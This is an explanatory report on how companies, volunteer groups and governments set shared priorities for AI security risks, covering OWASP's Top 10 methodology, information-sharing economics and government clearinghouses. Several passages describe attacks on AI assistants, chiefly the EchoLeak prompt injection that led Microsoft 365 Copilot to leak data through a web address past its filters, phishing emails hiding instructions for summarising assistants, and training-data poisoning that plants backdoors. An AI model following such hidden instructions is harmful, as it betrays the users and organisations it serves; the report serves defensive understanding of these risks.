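# How organisations agree on which AI security risks to tackle first

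## What does it mean to set AI security priorities together?

Organisations that build or use AI systems know of more security weaknesses than they can repair, so whoever sets the order of importance decides which repairs wait. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and, increasingly, protecting everything else from attackers who use AI. Since 2023, companies, volunteer communities and governments have begun to set priorities together through ranked lists, repair queues, research programmes and agreements about what to report to one another. In this report, priorities are shared when several organisations adopt the same order of importance for risks or flaws.

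Organisations are badly short of time even to fix flaws that everyone agrees are dangerous. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), software flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found, as CyberScoop reported, that they fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete repair rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover all software, and AI systems add to the same workload. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises teams that respond to attacks not to work first come, first served, because their resources are limited. It suggests that they weigh factors such as how critical the affected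 system is and how easily its owner could recover it.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk and incident

An office assistant built on a large language model can read an employee's email and files and answer questions about them. A large language model is a program that has learned to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. The model receives its operator's instructions, the employee's question and the text of any relevant email as one continuous text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish which parts it should follow. An outsider can therefore send the employee a message containing a hidden instruction, such as to look up confidential figures and put them where the outsider can read them. This is called prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

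In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security built a working attack of this sort against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025) retrace it in *EchoLeak*. The employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents, followed the hidden instruction and put confidential data in a web address, which the employee's software requested automatically. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a policy on which sites could supply images. Aim Security told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, and the details became public in June.

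Security people distinguish between several things that ordinary speech often confuses, as the email assistant shows. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system. Here, the threat is an outsider who wants the files and can write to the mailbox. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident. Here, the vulnerability is that the assistant acts on text from strangers and can send data out.

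In NIST's glossary, risk includes both the impact a threat would have and the likelihood that it occurs. The same flaw can therefore pose very different risks in different organisations. A successful prompt injection could be ruinous for a law firm whose assistant can open every client's file, but the same flaw would matter little in an assistant that can read only the canteen menu.

An incident is an event that actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or that violates or threatens to violate security rules. By this definition, EchoLeak was a vulnerability without a known incident, since Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. It still has an entry, CVE-2025-32711, in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each disclosed software flaw an identifier. People in this field often use "incident record" loosely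 to mean a public database entry about a flaw, an attack or a harm, so anyone who counts these records needs to know which of the three each one describes.

Attackers have since adopted the idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October, in which a single message targeted the human reader with a password-protected attachment and the AI assistant with hidden text. That text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice instructed the assistant to add a false task to its summary, to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so estimates of the risk's likelihood remain largely guesswork.

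### Attacks on AI systems and attacks with them

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, cites 2025 work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on how much material this takes. As few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to give models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. People used to assume that the attacker had to control a significant share of the data.

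An attacker may also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. The attacker can then run the model without its developer's controls. Supply-chain tampering introduces a weakness through the outside models, datasets and software components that a company builds into its product. It can combine with poisoning, since a few poisoned public documents may end up in the training data of many later models without the attacker breaking into any developer's systems.

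When attackers use AI as a tool, they can target any computer system. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that this greatly reduces the time an attacker needs, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws. Any of these might be in software that contains no AI, such as a payroll program.

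The two problems need different remedies. A flawed payroll program needs its code fixed, whereas the owner of an email assistant may do better to limit what the assistant can open and where it can send things. But the problems are hard to handle separately. Attackers can automate prompt injection, which makes it easier to repeat and adapt, and the engineers who repair AI systems also have to spend time fixing the ordinary software flaws that AI finds. A body that sets priorities for one problem therefore has some reason to consider the other.

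### Four things a group can rank

Much of the confusion about shared priorities comes from treating all lists as the same kind. A group may rank risk categories, which are classes of things that can go wrong. The best-known example is the Top 10 for language model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, ahead of supply-chain risks and of data and model poisoning. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs.

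A group may instead rank individual flaws in particular products. The KEV catalogue is a simple case because it either lists a flaw or does not. CISA calls it an "authoritative source" on flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used, and MeriTalk's *CISA Debuts New Vulnerability Reporting Form* explains how researchers and organisations can nominate additions.

Other groups choose subjects for joint work. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has four: securing the software supply chain for AI, preparing defenders for the use of AI by attackers and businesses, governing AI security risk, and designing secure AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions as well as produce text. A group may also decide which kinds of information its members should share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as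 a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. CoSAI and the Forum select these items without ranking them by importance.

A good ranking of one of these can't supply the rest. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company has forty prompt-injection flaws, each with an expected loss of $2,000 a year, and one flaw in how it handles a model's output, with an expected loss of $30,000 a year. Prompt injection is the larger category, with a total expected loss of $80,000. Yet if every repair costs the same, the company should fix the output flaw first, because no other single repair removes even a tenth as much expected loss. If one design change would fix all forty injection flaws for that same cost, the company should start with that change instead. A ranking of categories can't determine which repair should come first because it doesn't show how the loss is spread across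 flaws or what each repair would cost.

Real flaws also fall into more than one category. Reddy and Gujral assign the steps of EchoLeak to at least four entries on OWASP's 2023 list, including prompt injection, excessive agency and insecure output handling. Once Microsoft had repaired the flaw, no repair queue had to include it, but prompt injection stayed at the top of OWASP's list.

A group also can't derive its categories simply by counting flaws and incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's observation that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if incident counts decided the order. OWASP attributes this to defenders stopping so many attacks that few reach the public record. Assessors can also disagree about the severity of a single flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent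 Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

A serious risk can still be a poor choice for joint work if each company can deal with it alone or already knows the remedy. The essay on the OECD's site, which gives its writers' views rather than the organisation's, proposes that countries and developers pool resources on three problems: prompt injection, connecting agents to tools securely, and protecting models, weights and training data. Sensitive information disclosure, second on OWASP's list, is not one of the three, though it is a likely consequence of all of them. Poisoning, which OWASP places fifth, gets a priority of its own. The essay's case for this is largely that methods for detecting compromised models look promising but do not yet work reliably across models and settings, so coordinated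 research could be especially valuable. That argument does not depend on poisoning doing more damage today than leaked data.

The priority of sharing a piece of information depends on whether someone else lacks it and could use it, and on whether sharing it would help attackers. A company's most urgent problem may be an unrepaired flaw that it should not share widely, because attackers could use it. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to bypass its safeguards, might do modest harm at one developer but still be well worth reporting if it also works on other developers' models. The capabilities that worry the Frontier Model Forum may not involve a flaw, since a model can be dangerous even when it works as its developer built it to.

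### Who does the ranking

OWASP is an example of a volunteer community. Its contributors voted in several rounds to produce its first list of risks for language-model applications. The list is for the developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build such applications. OWASP's generative-AI project now has more than 30,000 members, and OWASP (2026) counted over 10,000 downloads of the new edition in the first 48 hours.

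The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose member firms build the most advanced AI models. In March 2025, the firms signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to those models.

CoSAI is a standards consortium and a project of OASIS Open, which hosts the development of technical standards. Sponsoring organisations fund it, and anyone may take part in the technical work for free. The co-chairs of its governing board come from Google and Cisco.

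Gold Eagle, which the Trump administration announced in July 2026, is a government clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws from many sources, checks them and coordinates what happens next. It sits in the Treasury, where engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is one of several options for companies, which by September had federal, state and private channels for reporting flaws found by AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

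| Body | What it ranks or selects | For whom | Power to make anyone act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Risk categories | Developers and security teams | None; readers choose whether to follow the list |
| Frontier Model Forum | Kinds of information to share | Its member companies | An agreement among members, with no authority over other firms |
| CoSAI | Subjects for joint work | Organisations that build, deploy or defend AI systems | None; it publishes guidance |
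| Gold Eagle | Individual software flaws | Software makers, infrastructure operators and government | It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them |

The last column has less in it than one might expect, especially for the government body. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a means of coordination and not a directive to companies. The executive order behind it, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to "voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. In the same order, however, the President told CISA to issue binding directives for the defence of civilian federal systems. A federal department could therefore be required to fix a flaw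 that a private hospital running the same software could, under this order, leave unfixed. Organisations outside government are in a position closer to that of organisations that help one another during an attack, which NIST describes as "usually peers without authority over each other". They can agree on a ranking of risks, but each still has to decide to spend its own engineers' time on it.

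## Why would separate organisations want the same priorities?

An organisation that follows a shared list gives up some freedom to deal with its own worst problems first. It may still gain, because many flaws also harm people other than their owner. Suppose (the figures are invented) that three firms each have two flaws, P and Q, and enough engineers to fix only one. Flaw P is in a firm's internal chatbot. If left unfixed, it will do 10 units of damage to that firm and none to anyone else. Flaw Q is in an AI agent that exchanges messages with the other firms' agents, so an attacker who takes it over can send them malicious instructions. If left unfixed, it will do 6 units of damage to its owner and 4 to each of the other two firms.

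A firm acting alone fixes P, because that saves it 10, while fixing Q would save it only 6. All three firms do this, and the group saves 30. But each repair of Q also saves the other two firms 4 each, for a total of 14, so the group would save 42 if everyone fixed Q. Each firm would then save 14 instead of 10, so none of them has to be altruistic to want the agreement.

Keeping to it is harder. One firm's savings depend on its own choice and on how many of the others fix Q:

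| | Both others fix Q | One other fixes Q | Neither fixes Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| This firm fixes Q | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| This firm fixes P | 18 | 14 | 10 |

If both partners keep to the agreement and fix Q, a firm that switches to P saves 18, with 10 from its own repair and 8 from theirs. Whatever its partners do, a firm saves 4 more by fixing P than by fixing Q. Economists call benefiting from the partners' repairs while switching to P free riding, and if all three firms switch, the group is back to saving 30. Putting Q at the top of a common list does not change these savings. The agreement holds only if breaking it costs a firm more than 4 in some other way, such as a fine or lost business.

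*GT-HarmBench*, a set of test dilemmas for AI models, includes a 2026 scenario in which two AI developers negotiate an informal standard for preventing misuse. Each does best if it quietly loosens its safeguards while the other enforces its own, because it then picks up the profitable borderline customers. The scenario is stylised, so it isn't evidence of how real developers behave.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

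In the example, every repair of Q helps a bit, whatever the other firms do, but many security problems don't work like this. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared several ways that people's separate contributions can combine into something they all share. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with the walls of a city. If the city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' work, the problem is one of total effort. If it depends on the lowest point of the wall, it is a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot problem.

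The safety of public training data depends roughly on the total effort put into removing poisoned documents, since each removal helps everyone who trains on the data. In Varian's model, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free ride. That firm stops when *v* × *R*′(*x*) = *c*, where *v* is the value it gets from a working system, *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *R*′(*x*) is the reliability that one more unit would add. A group of *n* identical firms should continue until *n* × *v* × *R*′(*x*) = *c*.

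As an illustration, suppose that the chance of failure after *x* months of work is e^(−*x*), and that a failure costs each firm ten times as much as a month's work. A firm that considers only itself stops when the chance of failure is 10%, however many others benefit. Three firms acting as one would continue until it fell to 3.3%, and ten firms until it fell to 1%. The shortfall in work therefore grows with the number of firms affected. The firm with the most to lose may also end up doing the work when another could do it more cheaply.

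Protecting model weights is a weakest-link problem if several companies host copies of the same secret model, since a thief needs only one copy. Blocking a jailbreak that works on several developers' models is close to a weakest-link problem, because a malicious user can go to any developer that hasn't blocked it. Each firm then wants to match the least careful of the others, up to the level of care it would choose anyway. Many outcomes are therefore stable, from no effort up to the level at which the least motivated firm stops.

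An agreement can help a lot here just by settling which of these outcomes everyone expects. Varian sees a legal standard of due care as a focal point of this kind. In the example, suppose that repairs of Q save each firm 14, but only if all three firms make them. A firm that switches to P saves 10 instead of 14, so it has no reason to switch. But if it suspects that another firm will switch, it should fix P, because its own repair of Q would save nothing. A shared list could then be enough by itself, if members believe the others will follow it. That belief is probably harder to sustain as the group grows. Varian also shows that when firms' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable with each added firm, because the firm with the highest costs determines how reliable the system is.

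A flaw in an open-source library that many firms use to load models is a best-shot problem, at least until someone writes the patch, because one correct patch will work for everybody. One reliable method for detecting models with hidden backdoors will also work for everybody. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* describes early work on such a method by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for telltale patterns in a model's behaviour after training.

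Common priorities can do harm if every firm acts on them. Suppose that Q is a single flaw in a shared library, that it costs each of the three firms 6, and that any one of them can fix it for all. If all three fix P, they save 30. If all three work on the library, they save only 18. They save the most, 38, when one firm fixes the library and the other two fix P. The firm that fixes the library saves 6 when it could have saved 10 by fixing P, so it needs at least 4 in compensation. The other two can afford this, since each gains 6 from its work. The firms therefore need to agree on who fixes the library and who pays for it.

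Laboratory evidence supports the basic theory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction that people free ride least in weakest-link problems and most in best-shot ones, and the results strongly confirmed it. Security departments may behave differently from experimental subjects, and real problems are often less clear-cut. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot cases as extremes, with "weaker link" and "better shot" situations in between. The jailbreak probably belongs in between, because a careless developer with a weak model helps attackers less than one with a strong model. The library flaw also becomes a different kind of problem once the patch exists, because every firm still has to install it.

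### When firms share what they know

Sharing information can let firms spend less on security without becoming less safe. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each try to minimise the sum of their security spending and their expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared work replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. If two firms would each spend $10 alone, and each shares half of its work, each can spend $6.67 and get the equivalent of another $3.33 from its partner, leaving both as safe as before.

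In other versions, security can rise or fall, depending on how much a partner's work reduces the value of a firm doing more itself. In one of Gordon and colleagues' formulas, a firm facing a potential loss of 100 would spend 9 alone and have a 10% chance of a breach. If it receives shared work worth 3, it spends 4 and its chance of a breach falls to 5%. In another formula, sharing cuts the firm's spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk increases its expected losses, but customers whose data it holds might object to that risk.

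These results assume that someone enforces the sharing. If each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome in the model is that neither shares anything. When firm A shares more, firm B cuts its own spending and so has less to pass back, which leaves A worse off. The model reaches this outcome even though it leaves out leaks, embarrassment and any advantage a competitor might gain.

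Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing organisation charge each member for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected if everyone behaved as the group would want. Each firm would then have reason to care about the others' losses as much as its own. But the organisation would have to verify those losses and know a great deal about each member's security, which seems a lot to ask of firms that are reluctant to share. The paper also cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. That fits the theory, though firms have many other reasons not to report incidents.

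Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customer demand. In their model, two firms with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Customers have more confidence in a firm when they know it learns from its competitor's security work, so sharing can increase demand, although leaks can reduce it. If the gain in demand is large enough compared with the customers a firm loses when its rival becomes more secure, then when one firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both. The effect is stronger when the firms compete more closely, because they gain more from anything that reduces price competition.

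Sharing therefore depends largely on whether buyers notice and reward cooperation. A bank choosing an AI assistant might well, but someone choosing a free chatbot probably wouldn't. If cooperation puts customers off, the firms in the model share nothing. Free riding can also return when security costs grow with sales, because sharing then lowers a rival's cost per sale, so the rival can undercut the firm that helped it.

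AI developers have another reason to hesitate, because a lab that warns about a dangerous capability also suggests that it has built a system advanced enough to have it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that helps defenders but may lead a rival to speed up its research. In this model, the labs furthest ahead have the most to lose from a rival speeding up, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding labs for reporting produces more warnings, but over a wide range of cases it also makes the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. Adding a confidential channel can reduce the acceleration that follows each public warning.

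This doesn't mean that labs should keep quiet. In the model, if a lab benefits from warning others only through a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even when they provoke a rival. It's also unclear how often warnings provoke rivals. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. Shared warnings can also lead rivals to protect themselves better. Ding cites August and colleagues (2025), in which firms that had underestimated a threat invested more in resilience after others shared signs of it.

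### The case for differing priorities

A shared ranking can be wrong for a firm with unusual exposure. In the original example, suppose that flaw P would cost one firm 20 instead of 10. If all three firms fix Q, they save 42 in total. If that firm fixes P while the other two fix Q, they save 48. The firms would reach the better result if each counted harm to others as fully as harm to itself and then made its own ranking. So it may be better for them to agree on how to weigh harms than on a single list.

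A firm might also worry that a public list of priorities shows attackers which risks defenders aren't addressing. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) weakens this objection somewhat. Its game-theoretic analysis supports the security community's long experience that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting scrutiny. But a list of priorities reveals which flaws will be left until later, which is different from revealing how a system works.

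The deeper worry is that defenders who think alike will make the same mistakes. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case against this kind of uniformity, which they saw in the dominance of Microsoft's software. Geer argued that if several operating systems each had a sizeable share of the market, a single attack would reach far fewer machines (eWeek, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). A critic quoted in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that attackers go after whatever is popular, and that the real weak link is how closely systems are connected. He may be right that every popular system attracts attacks, but diversity would still force attackers to develop more of them.

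Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated how many distinct attacks it takes to break a whole pool of AI models. For eight language models, the average was about 5.4. After further training on outputs from the same DeepSeek model, it fell to 4.1. For a pool of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1, and then to 1.7 after more training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a pool of ten small models, this collective robustness fell by 15.0% while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%, so testing one model at a time would have missed most of the change.

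These models shared training material, so the result counts against shared priorities only to the extent that firms with the same priorities also adopt the same defences. But two firms can both put prompt injection first and defend against it differently, one by restricting what its agents can do and the other by separating them from untrusted text. The case for a common priority is strong when one firm's flaw exposes the others, as with the connected agents. When a chatbot flaw hurts only the chatbot's owner, the critics are right and the owner should decide its priority.

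Diversity of judgement matters too, because nobody is certain which risks are greatest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, studied a similar problem in hiring. They found that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information than a single algorithm of the same quality, partly because a single one tends to favour familiar types of candidate over uncertain ones. But one algorithm that combines all the others can do at least as well, and often better, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether building it is practical. By analogy, a shared ranking could outperform separate ones if it pooled assessments that members had made independently, but it would gain much less if they had all started from last year's list.

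## How does a community vote become a ranked list of AI risks?

OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for language-model applications, usually called the 2023, 2025 and 2026 lists. It ranked the risks in the first two by vote alone. For the 2026 list it also counted incidents, and the two methods gave very different results for the risk in first place. The significance of that difference depends on details such as where the organisers drew the boundaries between risks and which databases they searched.

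### From 43 threats to ten risks

For the first list, OWASP brought together nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors, from AI and security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats and narrowed them to ten through several rounds of voting. Small teams then examined each of the ten and opened it to public review.

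Before anyone could vote, someone had to decide what counted as a single threat, and that decision can change the winner. If 100 people each vote for the risk they consider most serious, prompt injection might get 40 votes, data disclosure 35 and excessive agency 25. If the organisers had instead listed prompt injection as two threats, one for instructions that a user types and one for instructions hidden in documents, its supporters might have split 22 to 18. Data disclosure would then have won with 35 votes and excessive agency would have come second, even though no voter had changed their mind.

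Asking people to rank every risk doesn't remove the problem and can reverse the effect, so that splitting a risk in two helps it win. If a risk earns a point each time a voter places it above another, and 60 voters consider excessive agency worse than data poisoning while 40 think the opposite, excessive agency wins by 60 points to 40. The organisers then split poisoning into tampering with a model's original training data and tampering with the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. If everyone considers training-data poisoning slightly worse than fine-tuning poisoning, training-data poisoning gets 140 points, excessive agency 120 and fine-tuning poisoning 40. Training-data poisoning now wins because the 60 people who put excessive agency first also give it a point for ranking above fine-tuning poisoning.

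Splitting a category can raise or lower its ranking, depending on how the organisers count votes. In its account of the 2023 list, OWASP mentions the rounds of voting but doesn't explain how it counted the ballots. Holding several rounds probably helped by giving the teams a chance to merge near-duplicates.

The second list is dated 18 November 2024. A survey for a new edition was in preparation by February 2024, when RubensZimbres (2024) posted code in *OWASP-Survey* for preparing the survey data. Both the categories and their order changed. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI systems, OWASP merged model theft into unbounded consumption and divided insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain. It also added categories for leaks of a model's hidden instructions and for weaknesses in how systems search stored text.

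Excessive agency rose from eighth to sixth in the same edition that expanded its definition to include part of another category. The two lists alone can't show how much of the rise came from greater concern rather than the wider definition.

OWASP added no categories for 2026. It put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and attacks on fine-tuning under poisoning. According to Respan, OWASP said that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. That's a sensible precaution against the vote-splitting in the first example, but a broad category can collect votes from people worried about quite different things, who would want different defences.

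### The vote meets the incident record

OWASP (2026) released the third list on 3 August. According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, and 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail for them to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

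OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is a consensus product, and that a single noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. This was the result:

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 |
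| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching someone who should not have it | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Weaknesses in outside models, data and software | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering that changes how a model behaves | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, disrupts service or lets someone copy the model | 10 | 4 |
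| 7 | Misinformation | False or misleading output that people or systems rely on | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see | 7 | none |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how a system finds stored text to give to the model | 8 | none |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without proper checks | 5 | 2 |

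Several categories have changed their names and scope, so the earlier places are those of the closest predecessor in Respan's comparison.

Unbounded consumption climbed four places, the most of any risk. OWASP now defines it largely by its costs. An attacker can spend almost nothing on a request that triggers a lot of expensive computation. Improper output handling fell from second place to tenth over three editions. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributed its latest fall to other risks becoming more urgent, and warned against concluding that it had become safer. Rankings are relative, so a risk can fall to last place even while it is growing.

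Excessive agency attracted more comment. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as the entry on which the vote and the incidents agreed most clearly, though the same article calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry with full agreement. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, also singled out excessive agency in OWASP's announcement. If the vote and the incidents did agree, voting alone would have put excessive agency at or near third place, so its rise would come mostly from a change in practitioners' views rather than from the incident data.

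Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubted the ranking. He argued that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting that agency could leave an organisation less secure. This is a fair warning about crude restrictions, but OWASP's category covers only the powers that a task doesn't need. An agent whose task is repair could therefore hold repair permissions without falling under it.

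Reordering the list also causes practical problems, since companies use its numbers in tests, contracts and questionnaires. "LLM06" meant excessive agency on the 2025 list but now means unbounded consumption. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that the official site's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August, and told readers that nothing newer existed.

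### What a 75/25 weighting does

Prompt injection ranked first in the final list. It also came first in the vote, but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked seventh, after coming near the bottom of the vote and near the top on incidents. Whether the weights explain these rankings depends on what OWASP multiplied by them.

OWASP probably didn't use the simplest method, which is to average the ranks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. A risk that ranked second on both, as sensitive information disclosure probably did, would score 2 and beat it. The vote and the incidents agreed on disclosure, so it would have to rank fourth or lower on both for prompt injection to come out ahead, which would be strange for a risk that finished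 second overall.

A quarter is far too much weight on incidents for this method to produce the published winner. If *w* is the weight on incidents, prompt injection scores at least 1 + 10*w*, so it beats a risk that ranks second in both the vote and incidents only if *w* is below 10%. Raising *w* to a half could also move misinformation ahead of prompt injection. If misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and second on incidents, which fits the published descriptions, it would score 7.25 with OWASP's weights but 5.5 with equal ones, while prompt injection would score at least 6 with equal weights.

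OWASP may instead have added scores that preserve the size of each lead. Suppose higher numbers now mean greater risk, and prompt injection scores 100 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while disclosure scores 80 and 60. The totals are 76.25 and 75, so prompt injection narrowly wins. With these weights, a risk that leads the vote stays ahead if that lead is more than a third of its deficit on incidents.

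Under this method, the stated weights can be misleading. If every risk scores between 60 and 80 in the vote but anywhere from 0 to 100 on incidents, the vote can separate two risks by at most 0.75 × 20 = 15 points, while incidents can separate them by up to 0.25 × 100 = 25. Incidents would have more influence on the order than the vote, despite having a third of its weight. The usual fix is to rescale both sets of scores to the same spread before adding them.

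According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders said a quarter of the weight can move an entry by a tier when perception and evidence are far apart, but can't rewrite the list. Misinformation moved as they described, from near the bottom of the vote to the lower middle of the list, but prompt injection stayed in the same place even though its gap between perception and evidence was at least as striking.

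Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of the "defence effect", OWASP's name for defenders keeping attacks out of the record. ReversingLabs reports that the balance of vote and incidents determined every final position. These accounts imply different procedures. If a formula fixed the order, the reason for prompt injection's low incident count made no difference to the result, and the defence effect is at most an argument for having given incidents a small weight. If the editors kept prompt injection at the top because they distrusted its count, their judgement overrode the formula. Neither article explains how OWASP converted votes and incidents into numbers it could add together.

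A standard way to choose the weights is to assume that the vote and the incident count both estimate the same quantity, without bias and with independent errors. The most accurate average then weights each one in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its errors. A 75/25 split between the vote and the incident count is right if the count has three times the error variance of the vote, which is quite plausible for a first attempt at collecting the data.

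This weighting assumes that neither measure is biased, but OWASP itself believes that the count for prompt injection is too low. A single weight can't correct a bias in one category. Someone who accepted the defence effect would raise that count, and could then give the other counts rather more than a quarter of the weight. The vote may be biased too. Voters choose to take part, and many of them have presumably seen prompt injection at the top of the list since 2023. If so, the third vote in its favour is weaker evidence than the first.

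### Why so few prompt injections reach the record

The defence effect could well be real. But an attack has to pass through several stages before it adds one to the count for prompt injection. It must succeed, someone must publish it in a database that OWASP searched, and a classifier must then file it under prompt injection. A low count could come from any of these stages. Here are three invented cases, each starting with 10,000 attempted attacks:

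| | Attacks that succeed | Successes that reach a database | Entries filed as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Little reporting | 2,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Poor sorting | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |

Anyone who sees only the last column can't tell these two cases apart, even though twenty times as many attacks succeed in the second as in the first.

Companies have little reason to publicise an attack that fooled their assistant, and there is some evidence that many don't. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report*, 15% of respondents said they had had a security incident involving generative AI in the past year, most often prompt injection, data leakage or biased outputs. Prompt injection is therefore among the most common incidents in the survey, yet it falls outside the top ten in public databases. The likeliest explanation is that most cases never become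 public. The same report found that only a fraction of organisations had the guardrails or expertise to secure the AI they were adopting. Strong defences are therefore less likely to be the main reason for prompt injection's low ranking, since attackers can target organisations that lack them. However, Lakera sells AI security, and its respondents may have counted attempts that did no damage.

Vulnerability databases also suit some risks better than others. A CVE entry identifies a flaw in a particular product. If a customer talks a shop's chatbot into offering an unreasonable discount, the shop will probably rewrite the chatbot's instructions without requesting a CVE number. The catalogue does include some prompt injection flaws, such as EchoLeak. But it has one entry per flaw, however many victims there are, so a technique that works against thousands of privately built assistants could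 produce fewer entries than a handful of ordinary coding errors in popular software.

The ranking also depends on how records are sorted into categories. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while sensitive information disclosure is a result, and EchoLeak involved both because it used prompt injection to expose sensitive information. A classifier that has to choose one category will probably go by what the entry describes, and public reports often give more detail about what leaked than about how. OWASP also couldn't sort 1,075 records, 14% of the total, which adds to the uncertainty. If the sorted records had been spread evenly over ten categories, each would have held about 660, so the unsorted ones could have moved almost any risk up or down the list.

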